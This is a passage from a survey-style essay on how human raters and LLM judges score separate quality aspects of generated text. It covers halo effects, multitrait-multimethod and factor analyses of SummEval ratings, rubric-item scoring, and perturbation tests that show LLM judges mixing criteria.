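Gong and Mao tested whether the related ratings influence the last step by replacing them with random numbers when rating the overall quality of replies in Topical-Chat. The correlation with human ratings fell below that from asking for the target rating alone. The final rating therefore depends on the numbers in the prompt as well as the text. When the prompt for coherence contains ratings of relevance and conciseness, the coherence score will partly reflect those too. This may bring it closer to human ratings, because human coherence ratings also vary with relevance, but it makes the score a less specific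 measure of coherence.

*X-Eval* applies the idea to a trained evaluator. In a second stage of training, Liu and colleagues write out the human ratings of the other aspects as sentences and add them to the input. They say, for example, that naturalness and engagingness tend to correlate in conversations, so one can offer clues about the other.

### Training a judge to follow any criterion

Defining an aspect in the prompt helps only if the model follows the definition. In 2023 the large commercial models did this much better than the open ones, and Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model, Prometheus, to do the same. Prometheus takes four inputs: an instruction given to a language model, the response to be rated, a criterion with a description of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. It writes an explanation and then a score.

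To train the evaluator model Prometheus, researchers wrote 50 criteria, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000. One criterion was whether a response is formal enough to send to one's boss. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each criterion and five responses to each instruction, one intended to merit each score from 1 to 5. The intended scores served as labels for the resulting 100,000 responses. On 45 new test cases, each with its own criterion, Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's.

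Kim and colleagues also trained smaller versions without some of the inputs and compared them on their own test set, where GPT-4 had supplied the scores:

| Training | Criteria seen in training | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| Without the criterion | 0.837 | 0.745 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 |

Removing the criterion lowered the correlation by only 0.02 when the test criteria had appeared in training, and by 0.10 when they were new. Removing the reference answer lowered it by about 0.22 in both cases. This is probably because a response written to deserve a 1 is worse than one written to deserve a 5 in ways any reader would notice, and a reference answer makes the difference plain. The criterion matters more when it is unfamiliar, as Kim and colleagues point out, but a judge can reach a high correlation on such data without following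 the criterion closely.

Later models extended this approach to more tasks. Themis, described earlier, accepts a criterion for many kinds of text, and *UFEval* (Hong, Ying and colleagues, 2025) added images. *UFEval* arranges 112 aspects in a tree with overall quality at the root. One branch holds aspects that apply to any output of a given type, such as fluency for text, and the other holds aspects specific to certain tasks, such as engagingness for stories.

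FRABench, a dataset for training and testing evaluators, contains 60,400 pairs of responses and 325,000 labels, each comparing two responses on one aspect. People supplied the labels for three aspects of images, and GPT-4o supplied the rest, including all those for text. UFEval, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on part of this data, takes a question, two responses and an aspect, and returns an explanation with relative scores.

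Hong and colleagues held back ten kinds of task and 27 aspects from UFEval's training. On the held-out text aspects, UFEval agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 83.0% of cases and with human labels in 78.3%. Before training, the same model's agreement was 54.5% and 49.1%. GPT-4o, which had labelled the training data, agreed with the human labels in 83.2% of cases, so the small model came close to it.

The paper attributes this success on new aspects to the connections between aspects. Learning to judge naturalness, for example, should help with judging engagement. But the model may instead be judging overall quality. If the better response in a pair is usually better on most aspects, a model that picks the better response overall will also match most of the labels for an aspect it has never seen. Testing this would require pairs in which the response that is better overall is worse on the new aspect.

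### Checking one item at a time

In 2025 and 2026 many evaluations moved from broad aspects to rubrics of small, checkable items. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the practice, defines a rubric for language models as an organized set of explicit criteria, divided into independent units that a judge can check separately. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark in which five language models grade every response, requires each item to test exactly one thing and be independent of the other items.

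Suppose an editor wants to check summaries of the palace story. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rejects items like "The summary is accurate" as vague. "The summary names the person who fell" is more specific, but the judge would have to find the answer elsewhere, and the paper's rules require an item to contain everything needed to check it. "The summary states that the guard fell and that he dropped his rifle" contains the answers but combines two facts, so no verdict is correct for a summary that states only one. Splitting it gives a usable item: "The summary states that the guard fell."

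The judge then receives the summary and this item and answers yes or no. For the smooth summary, in which the tourist seems to be the one who falls, the answer should be no. For the stuttering summary, which has its facts right, it should be yes. The repeated "camera camera camera" shouldn't affect this verdict, and a second item can cover it:

| Item | Points | Smooth summary | Stuttering summary |
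|---|---|---|---|
| The summary states that the guard fell | 5 | No | Yes |
| No sentence repeats a word by mistake | 3 | Yes | No |

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, describe how to turn such verdicts into a score, following HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. If item $k$ is worth $p_k$ points and $v_k$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k p_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k > 0} p_k}.$$

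The smooth summary gets 3/8 and the stuttering one 5/8. Items for serious mistakes, such as unsafe medical advice, have negative points, so a yes answer lowers the score. The result is again an overall score, but readers can still check the separate verdicts to see what went wrong.

An item's wording ties the verdict to a specific fact or fault more closely than a word such as "coherence" does, but not necessarily to one aspect. A summary fails the first item if it never mentions the fall or if it says the tourist fell. SummEval would count the omission against relevance and the error against consistency. A rubric author who wants aspect scores would need separate items for omissions and errors.

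Rubric items written for a single question seem to work better than general ones. Dhole and Agichtein had language models choose between good and bad answers to medical questions, and the models chose correctly more often with items that doctors had written for that question than with items shared across many questions. Both answers often satisfied the shared items, which led to ties. However, the test favoured the question-specific items. The bad answers came from a model that had received the rubrics of other, random questions, so they were likely to miss what the specific items required. Question-specific items are also laborious to write, and the rubrics that a language model produced without examples matched the doctors' rubrics poorly.

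Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compare judging rubric items one at a time with judging the whole rubric at once. They treat separate judging as the main method because of halo effects, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its ratings of others. Their main conclusions about how the judges compare were the same with either method. Their software, *Autorubric* (2026), sends a separate request for every combination of judge and item, so three judges and ten items need 30 requests.

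They also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. For yes-or-no items, this is close to what UniEval did in 2022, except that the user writes the items. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but they were significantly more accurate than either one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

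All these judges were less reliable when they had to choose a level on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch used seven datasets with criteria rated on a scale and gave every judge the same wording. On each dataset, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, average agreement (a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.66 among Jev and the LLM judges and 0.31 between them and the human ratings. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower ratings on average than people did.

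Errors in the human ratings could explain part of this gap. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions, such as how many small mistakes a text can contain and still earn a 4. A definition of an aspect doesn't necessarily specify what separates a 3 from a 4. The raters worked from each dataset's original instructions, while the judges read new versions of the criteria.

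## Do human ratings keep the aspects apart, and how is that tested?

If raters who were asked about coherence partly judged relevance, a metric could match their ratings closely and still be a poor measure of coherence.

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how raters colour their judgments of separate features with "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole" (quoted in Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012, *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*). This halo effect can also start from a rater's view of a single aspect. One of Thorndike's examples was a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices, which he considered too high to be real. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that Thorndike was only comparing the correlation with common sense, and propose a test that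 doesn't depend on guessing what the correlation should be.

### Crowd workers and experts in SummEval

Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect in their own crowd ratings. For each aspect, they plotted how much the five workers' scores for a summary differed from one another, and the four plots looked much the same. They suggest that the workers may not have distinguished the aspects well enough, so that a summary's overall quality biased all its scores. The plots are weak evidence for this, because people can disagree by similar amounts about four quite separate qualities. The average ratings for the palace story are more revealing:

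| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Smooth, with wrong facts | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Correct, with stuttering sentences | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

For the stuttering summary, the experts' average ratings span 3.3 points across aspects, while the crowd workers' span only 0.4. The crowd workers gave the summary with wrong facts a higher consistency rating than the one with correct facts. Fabbri and colleagues think the workers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. But the workers rated the stuttering summary lowest of the three on every aspect, so they may simply have disliked it.

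Careless rating would also produce flat averages, since random scores average out near the middle of the scale, and it would fit the near-zero correlation between the crowd's scores and the experts'. But random scores would give an agreement of about 0, and the crowd workers' agreement with one another was 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' in their first round (0.41). The workers seem to have shared some standard that the experts didn't, so agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are rating the aspect named on the form.

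The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see one another's scores while reconsidering their own. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled scores towards the first-round average, although they encouraged the experts to remain critical. Some of the increase probably came from correcting mistakes and some from conformity. Any conformity is a problem for Campbell and Fiske's test, which works best when raters judge independently.

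### The multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. For generated text, the traits are aspects and the methods can be different raters. Here is an invented example in which Anna and Ben both rate the coherence and fluency of the same texts:

| | Anna, coherence | Anna, fluency | Ben, coherence | Ben, fluency |
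|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, coherence | (0.85) | | | |
| Anna, fluency | 0.50 | (0.85) | | |
| Ben, coherence | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Ben, fluency | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how closely a rater's scores would match if he or she rated the same texts again. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the other values:

1. Anna's and Ben's ratings of the same aspect should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at 0.55.
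2. This correlation should exceed the 0.20 between Anna's ratings of one aspect and Ben's ratings of the other.
3. It should also exceed the 0.50 between one person's ratings of the two aspects.
4. With three or more aspects, the pairs that correlate most strongly within one rater should also do so across raters.

Ratings that meet the first requirement show evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different raters' scores for the same aspect agree. The other three requirements concern discriminant validity, the degree to which scores for different aspects really differ.

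The table can also separate a rater's halo from real overlap between aspects. Suppose that rater $r$'s score for aspect $a$ is the sum of the text's true level on that aspect, the rater's general impression of the text, and random error:

$$x_{ra} = t_a + h_r + e_{ra}$$

If these three parts are unrelated, the two raters' impressions are independent, and every set of ratings has variance 1, then the correlations between coherence ($c$) and fluency ($f$) are

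$$\text{same rater: } \text{cov}(t_c, t_f) + \text{var}(h), \qquad \text{different raters: } \text{cov}(t_c, t_f).$$

The difference is $\text{var}(h)$, the variance due to halo, which is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 in the example. The remaining 0.20 is real overlap, because coherent texts tend to be fluent whoever rates them. But if Anna and Ben share a bias, such as favoring long texts, it also raises the correlation across raters and is mistaken for real overlap.

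Real data can fail these tests badly. In a 1934 study reprinted by Campbell and Fiske, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

### Three experts and four aspects

In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made such a table for SummEval's three experts. It gives Kendall's tau for every pair of expert and aspect. They apparently calculated tau from system averages, since the experts' combined coherence and relevance scores correlate at 0.69, the same system-level figure Ernst and colleagues report.

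Different experts' ratings of the same aspect correlated at 0.40 to 0.81, with the lowest values for fluency (0.40 to 0.63). One expert's ratings of different aspects generally correlated less strongly. The main exception was coherence and relevance. One expert's ratings of these two aspects correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as different experts' ratings of coherence (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same underlying characteristic under both names.

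If halo caused this, one expert's coherence and relevance ratings should correlate more strongly than one expert's coherence ratings and another's relevance ratings. These averages, calculated from the table of Xiao and colleagues, make the comparison for every pair of aspects:

| Aspects | Same expert | Different experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and relevance | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.55 | 0.57 |
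| Consistency and fluency | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The columns barely differ, and for five of the six pairs the correlation is slightly higher across experts. An individual expert's halo therefore can't be the main reason that coherence and relevance correlate in these averages. The systems that wrote more coherent summaries may really have chosen more relevant content, or the experts may have shared the same idea of a good summary. The comparison could still miss some halo, because seeing one another's scores may have made the experts score more alike, and because an impression that raises one summary's scores and lowers another's largely cancels over 100 articles.

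Expert 1's fluency ratings fail Campbell and Fiske's second requirement because they correlate more strongly with the other experts' relevance ratings (0.74 and 0.72) than with their fluency ratings (0.53 and 0.63). A likely reason is that 15 of the 17 systems have average fluency ratings between 4.4 and 5, which leaves few differences for the experts to agree on.

### Looking for factors behind the ratings

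Xiao and colleagues also used factor analysis, which tests whether a few unobserved quantities, or factors, can explain the correlations among many scores. They assumed four factors, one for each aspect, and let each of the twelve sets of ratings depend only on the factor for its own aspect. In simplified form, the model for rating $j$ is

$$X_j = \lambda_j f_{a(j)} + U_j,$$

where $f_{a(j)}$ is the factor for the aspect being rated, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the rating depends on it, and $U_j$ is everything else, including error. The experts gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, and usually high ones, so the full model also estimates the thresholds at which an expert moves from one rating to the next. Expert 3 gave a 5 more readily than the others for consistency and less readily for coherence and relevance.

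The model fitted well. Its comparative fit index, for which 1 is ideal, was 0.999, and its error of approximation was 0.047, where less than 0.05 usually counts as good. But the factors were far from independent:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.51 | | |
| Fluency | 0.56 | 0.68 | |
| Relevance | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

These correlations are between factors, so they exclude the error in individual ratings. For Expert 1, the loadings were 0.90 for coherence and 0.79 for relevance. The model therefore implies a correlation of 0.90 × 0.86 × 0.79, or 0.61, between the two ratings before they are rounded to whole numbers.

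The coherence and relevance factors correlate at 0.86, so they share about 74% of their variance. Four factors can describe the ratings, but this doesn't establish that all four are needed. A stricter test would merge coherence and relevance into one factor and check whether the fit became worse. The model also fits well without a factor for an expert's general impression, which is a further sign that individual halo was modest.

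Xiao and colleagues call the structure of the ratings "conflated". They see a possible problem in how the experts rated, because SummEval defines coherence and relevance as distinct. But the definitions overlap in practice. An off-topic sentence makes a summary both less organized and less relevant, so a careful expert should lower both scores. Xiao and colleagues recommend reviewing the definitions and instructions, and checking whether the test set contains enough summaries that are good on one aspect and bad on another.

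### The same test on G-Eval

Xiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with G-Eval, the LLM judge that rates one defined aspect per prompt, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The next table shows how the GPT-4 version's scores correlated with the experts' combined ratings:

| G-Eval score | Experts' coherence | Experts' consistency | Experts' fluency | Experts' relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
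| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

G-Eval's coherence score correlated more strongly with the experts' fluency and relevance ratings (0.75 each) than with their coherence ratings (0.65). That difference amounts to about seven of the 136 pairs of systems, so it wouldn't mean much alone. Treating the two versions of G-Eval as two raters gives stronger evidence. These averages come from the tables of Xiao and colleagues:

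| Average correlation | Three experts | Two versions of G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Same aspect, different raters | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Different aspects, same rater | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Different aspects, different raters | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The experts' ratings agree far more on the same aspect than across different aspects. With G-Eval, agreement is highest on average between different aspects rated by the same model, which is the pattern a halo effect produces. Knowing which version of G-Eval gave a score is more informative here than knowing which aspect it rated. Newer LLM judges need to be tested separately.

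For consistency, Xiao and colleagues prefer SummaQA, which checks whether a model can answer questions about the article from the summary. It correlates with consistency slightly less than G-Eval's consistency score does, but they describe it as reacting only to consistency. But in earlier results from Fabbri and colleagues, SummaQA had a tau of 0.60 with consistency and 0.41 with fluency, so it is less specific than Xiao and colleagues describe.

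### One name for several qualities

Raters can keep the aspects apart and still use a name for a different quality than raters in another study did, as happened with "relevance" in Newsroom and SummEval. In 2020, Howcroft and colleagues reviewed twenty years of human evaluations of generated text and found that papers use one name for different qualities and different names for the same quality. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) still cites this inconsistency as a reason for caution.

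Two evaluations of systems that turn structured data into sentences divide the aspects differently. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) groups relevance, correctness and adequacy under "informativeness". In the 2020 WebNLG competition, people rated relevance, correctness and data coverage separately, according to *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021).

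Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, distinguish clear definitions that conflict from definitions too vague to follow. They also describe interviews in which Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that raters may confuse aspects such as fluency and grammaticality when these aren't clearly defined. One definition of fluency that Hu and colleagues tested reads only "measures whether the target is fluent". Their detailed version requires sentences to be grammatical, clear in meaning and free of repetition, whereas SummEval counts redundancy under relevance.

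### Confused raters or good systems?

When ratings of two aspects correlate, the raters may have confused the aspects, or systems that are good at one may also be good at the other. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call the error of judgment illusory halo and the actual overlap between the qualities true halo.

The size of a correlation between ratings is a poor guide to whether the qualities really overlap (true halo) or the raters fail to separate them (illusory halo). In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real overlap between qualities varied widely. The correlations in their ratings changed only slightly, and only extreme differences in real overlap changed them reliably. *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993) recommends that applied researchers stop using measures of halo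 as outcomes, because true and illusory halo are so hard to separate.

An experiment can separate a rater's general impression from an attribute by changing the impression and leaving the attribute unchanged. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who was warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent differed in the same direction. When 34 other students watched the tapes without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so he hadn't simply looked friendlier in the warm interview.

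The students weren't aware of the effect. Most said that their liking for him hadn't influenced the other ratings, and those who saw the cold interview believed that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. So raters saying that they judged each aspect separately is little evidence that they did.

In a similar experiment, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) studied how people and AI judge literary style by swapping the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" between texts. On most criteria, including voice and fit with the genre, judges favoured whichever text had the "human" label. The labels had less effect on judgments of clarity and coherence. Judges found one text less coherent under both labels, though even less so when it was labelled as AI-written.

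These experiments show that halo exists, but not how much of an ordinary correlation it explains. Lai and colleagues measured this by having different people rate different qualities. They used 2,000 school essays, which raters scored from 0 to 3 for development of ideas, organization, voice, and conventions such as grammar. Four groups of 40 raters each scored one quality, and another group of 40 scored all four. The table compares the correlations between the scores:

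| Qualities | Separate raters for each | Same raters for both |
|---|---|---|
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Having the same raters score every quality raised each correlation between qualities by 0.12 to 0.17, but most of the correlation remained when different people rated each quality. Using only scores from separate raters and correcting for error, Lai and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.99 between organization and voice. They conclude that the scores distinguish at best two qualities, conventions and everything else, and that even these correlate at 0.85.

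Some of the remaining correlation may not be real overlap. A rater who scores only organization can still mark an essay down for poor spelling. If raters in every group do this, their scores will correlate even though each rater scored only one quality. Lai and colleagues found that the separate groups' scores had something in common beyond the four qualities, which they thought odd. They didn't assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age.

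Researchers can reduce this influence by withholding information that a rater doesn't need. In the competition described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, crowd workers rated overall quality while they could see the input data. They rated naturalness in a separate task without the data, so an incorrect fact was less likely to affect their judgment. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, separate tasks lower the correlations between aspects but cost more.

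For summaries, a convincing design would combine separate raters with deliberate damage to single aspects. One group would rate all four aspects, and four more groups would rate one aspect each, with the fluency raters seeing no article. Some of the summaries would have ungrammatical sentences but the same content and order as the originals. The two explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | If raters confuse the aspects | If good systems are good at everything |
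|---|---|---|
| Separate raters instead of one rater for both aspects | The correlation falls | The correlation stays about the same |
| Grammar damaged, order of sentences unchanged | Coherence ratings fall too | Coherence ratings stay about the same |
| Only summaries from one system | The correlation remains | The correlation mostly disappears |

SummEval's existing ratings allow a rough version of the last comparison. In Ernst and colleagues' figures, the correlation between fluency and relevance drops the most from system averages to single summaries, so differences between systems probably explain much of it. The correlation between coherence and relevance drops much less. Errors in individual ratings also lower the single-summary correlations, so part of each drop is not due to differences between systems.

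The full design would be expensive. SummEval had three experts rate each summary, whereas assigning three separate raters to each of the four aspects would require twelve people per summary, plus the group that rates every aspect.

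## Do language models keep the aspects apart when they judge?

LLM judges often mix up the aspects, and it is not clear that newer models have stopped doing so. Xiao and colleagues found overlapping scores for G-Eval, which is one sign of this, but scores can also overlap because the texts are good or bad in every respect. A perturbation test is more decisive because it damages one aspect and leaves the others roughly unchanged.

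### Eighteen kinds of damage

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu and colleagues ran what appears to be the first systematic test of this kind on LLM judges. They read about 300 papers, settled on definitions of 11 aspects, and arranged them as a tree. Overall quality is at the top, readability and adequacy are below it, and narrower aspects such as grammaticality and non-contradiction (not conflicting with the source) are further down. Damage to a narrow aspect should lower only the scores for that aspect and the broader ones that contain it.

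They took 1,000 texts (400 summaries, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables) and damaged each in 18 ways. Simple rules produced four kinds of damage, such as spelling mistakes, and GPT-4 produced the other 14 from handwritten examples. Forty annotators checked a sample, with four people per item. When they had detailed definitions, their judgments of which aspects the damage affected matched the tree in 94.4% of cases.

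One text summarizes a chat in which Brian tells Josh that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung tablet would be cheaper. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian calls Apple the best brand and warns Josh against Samsung. The new sentences are as fluent as the old ones. The judge then rated the texts from 1 to 5 on one aspect per request. Undamaged texts scored around 5, so a score could fall by about 4 points at most. These are GPT-3.5's average drops for five kinds of damage:

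| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Added details not in the source | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

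Facts that conflicted with the source lowered the fluency score GPT-3.5 gave by 2.80 points, about three-quarters of the 3.68-point drop in non-contradiction. GPT-3.5 could detect the conflict only because the prompt included the source. The evaluator by Jain and colleagues couldn't lower a fluency score for this reason, because its fluency prompt leaves out the article.

GPT-3.5 also reacted too little to some kinds of damage. Swapping sentences lowered the coherence score by only 0.15, slightly less than it lowered the fluency score, although the annotators agreed that it harmed coherence. But spelling mistakes affected the grammaticality and fluency scores far more than the informativeness score, so GPT-3.5 separated these aspects to some extent.

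GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, was better than GPT-3.5 at penalizing relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage, especially grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, the smaller model that Kim and colleagues trained to follow user-written criteria, did worst at both and barely distinguished the aspects.

Hu and colleagues then tried several remedies:

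- Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements.
- Having it list the relevant errors before rating helped in some cases.
- So did having it check its first rating against the criterion and revise it.
- Adding the definitions of the other aspects was no more dependable.

None of these had a generally significant effect. When the criterion was left empty, the judges still reacted strongly to grammatical errors and contradictions. Hu and colleagues infer that the models have a default way of evaluating that they apply regardless of the prompt. That would explain why asking about one aspect at a time didn't solve the problem.

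### Why correlated scores are weaker evidence

Before the perturbation test, Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the summaries in SummEval. Its scores for different aspects mostly correlated more strongly than the experts' scores did. This looks like mixing, but the higher correlations could also result from less random error. If two aspects really correlate at $r$, and a rater's scores for them have reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, the correlation we can expect to observe is

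$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}.$$

Suppose the true correlation between coherence and relevance is 0.6. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 on both aspects would show a correlation of 0.30, and one with a reliability of 0.95 would show 0.57, even if neither confused the aspects. Hu and colleagues averaged 20 answers from GPT-3.5 for each rating, which removes much of its random error. But GPT-3.5 also brought other aspects into its written explanations when it assessed fluency, which random error can't account for.

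The same problem affects the most striking correlations in later work. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. In a single response, the judge compares a chatbot's answer with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gives an overall verdict. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges can't meaningfully separate the criteria.

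Correlations this high make the five scores nearly interchangeable for ranking, but they do not show that the judge mixes up the criteria. A stronger chatbot probably gives more correct, more complete and better-written answers, so even a judge that kept the criteria apart would give correlated scores. Testing whether the judge keeps them apart would require answers whose qualities conflict, such as a correct answer in poor style and a wrong one in good style, or human ratings of the same answers.

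Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their scores on the criteria. They fitted a regression

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$ and $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The variance that neither version explained was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

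This result fits poorly with the idea that a judge bases all five criterion scores and the overall verdict on one impression, because the criterion scores would then predict the verdict very well. DeepSeek's verdicts must depend largely on chance or on something outside the five criteria. The correlations may be high despite random error if they compare averages for whole chatbots, since errors in single comparisons cancel out in an average.

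### Halo in language models and in trained raters

Human raters also show halo effects, so it matters whether LLM judges are any worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on essay scoring, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve models, including versions of Claude, Amazon's Nova, Llama and Qwen, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a collection in which two trained raters had scored every essay.

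Sunkavalli's measure of halo starts from a model of how an essay gets its score. Suppose that judge $j$ scores essay $n$ on competency $d$ for the $r$-th time. If $p_k$ is the probability of score level $k$, the odds of that level against the one below it are

$$\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \exp(q_n - s_j - c_d - u_r - t_k).$$

Here $q_n$ is the essay's quality, $s_j$ the judge's severity and $c_d$ the difficulty of the competency. The other terms allow for differences between repetitions and between score levels. The residual is the difference between the actual score in a competency and the score the model predicts. If a judge rates one essay above prediction on all five competencies and another below on all five, its residuals correlate between competencies. Halo is the average of these correlations.

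The planned comparison used the Portuguese essays for the LLM judges and two sets of English essays, 7 and 8, for the trained raters. Sunkavalli later had the LLM judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one model to all the scores in each set. This reversed the result:

| Comparison | Halo of LLM judges | Halo of trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays, separate models | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 (set 7), 0.26 (set 8) |
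| Set 7, same model | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8, same model | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The first row suggests that LLM judges have at least as much halo as trained people, but the other two suggest they usually have less. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and acknowledges adding the second comparison after seeing the first result, in response to a reviewer.

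In set 7, the two human raters' estimated halo rose from almost nothing to 0.36 and 0.47 in the joint model, even though their scores hadn't changed. This is probably because eleven of the thirteen raters in that model were language models, so the estimate of an essay's quality follows their scores. When a person scores a whole essay higher or lower than the language models do, the difference counts as halo. The joint comparison may therefore overstate human halo, and adding more human raters would help show by how much.

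On the Portuguese essays, the LLM judges' raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, generally higher than their halo values of 0.15 to 0.49. The human scores of the same essays correlated at 0.64. Sunkavalli attributes most of the correlation to real differences in ability, because students who do well on one competency tend to do well on others. The judges' high correlations alone would therefore have been poor evidence of halo.

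### One criterion per request or all at once

A judge that scores several criteria in one response has the other criteria and its own earlier scores in its context. Sunkavalli removed both by using a separate request for each competency, in a test on 125 Portuguese essays with six cheaper models. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Part of this drop may be due to random variation between requests, which lowers correlations. Even so, separate requests are the best-supported remedy so far for halo that arises within a single response.

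*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the verdicts that open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families give on the same response when they see each rubric item alone and when they see up to ten items together. A judge that treats items independently should give the same verdicts both times. On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of items, but its verdicts on all of a conversation's items stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is about what we would expect from the first. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, the chance that all ten do is $0.887^{10}$, or 30%.

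Chance variation between runs doesn't fully explain the changes, because every model's results matched at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same evaluation. The changes also grew with the number of items. On answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two items and 0.36 with eight.

This interference can also push scores apart, whereas a halo effect would pull them together. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately. When it judged them together with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The model may have begun to compare the criteria with one another.

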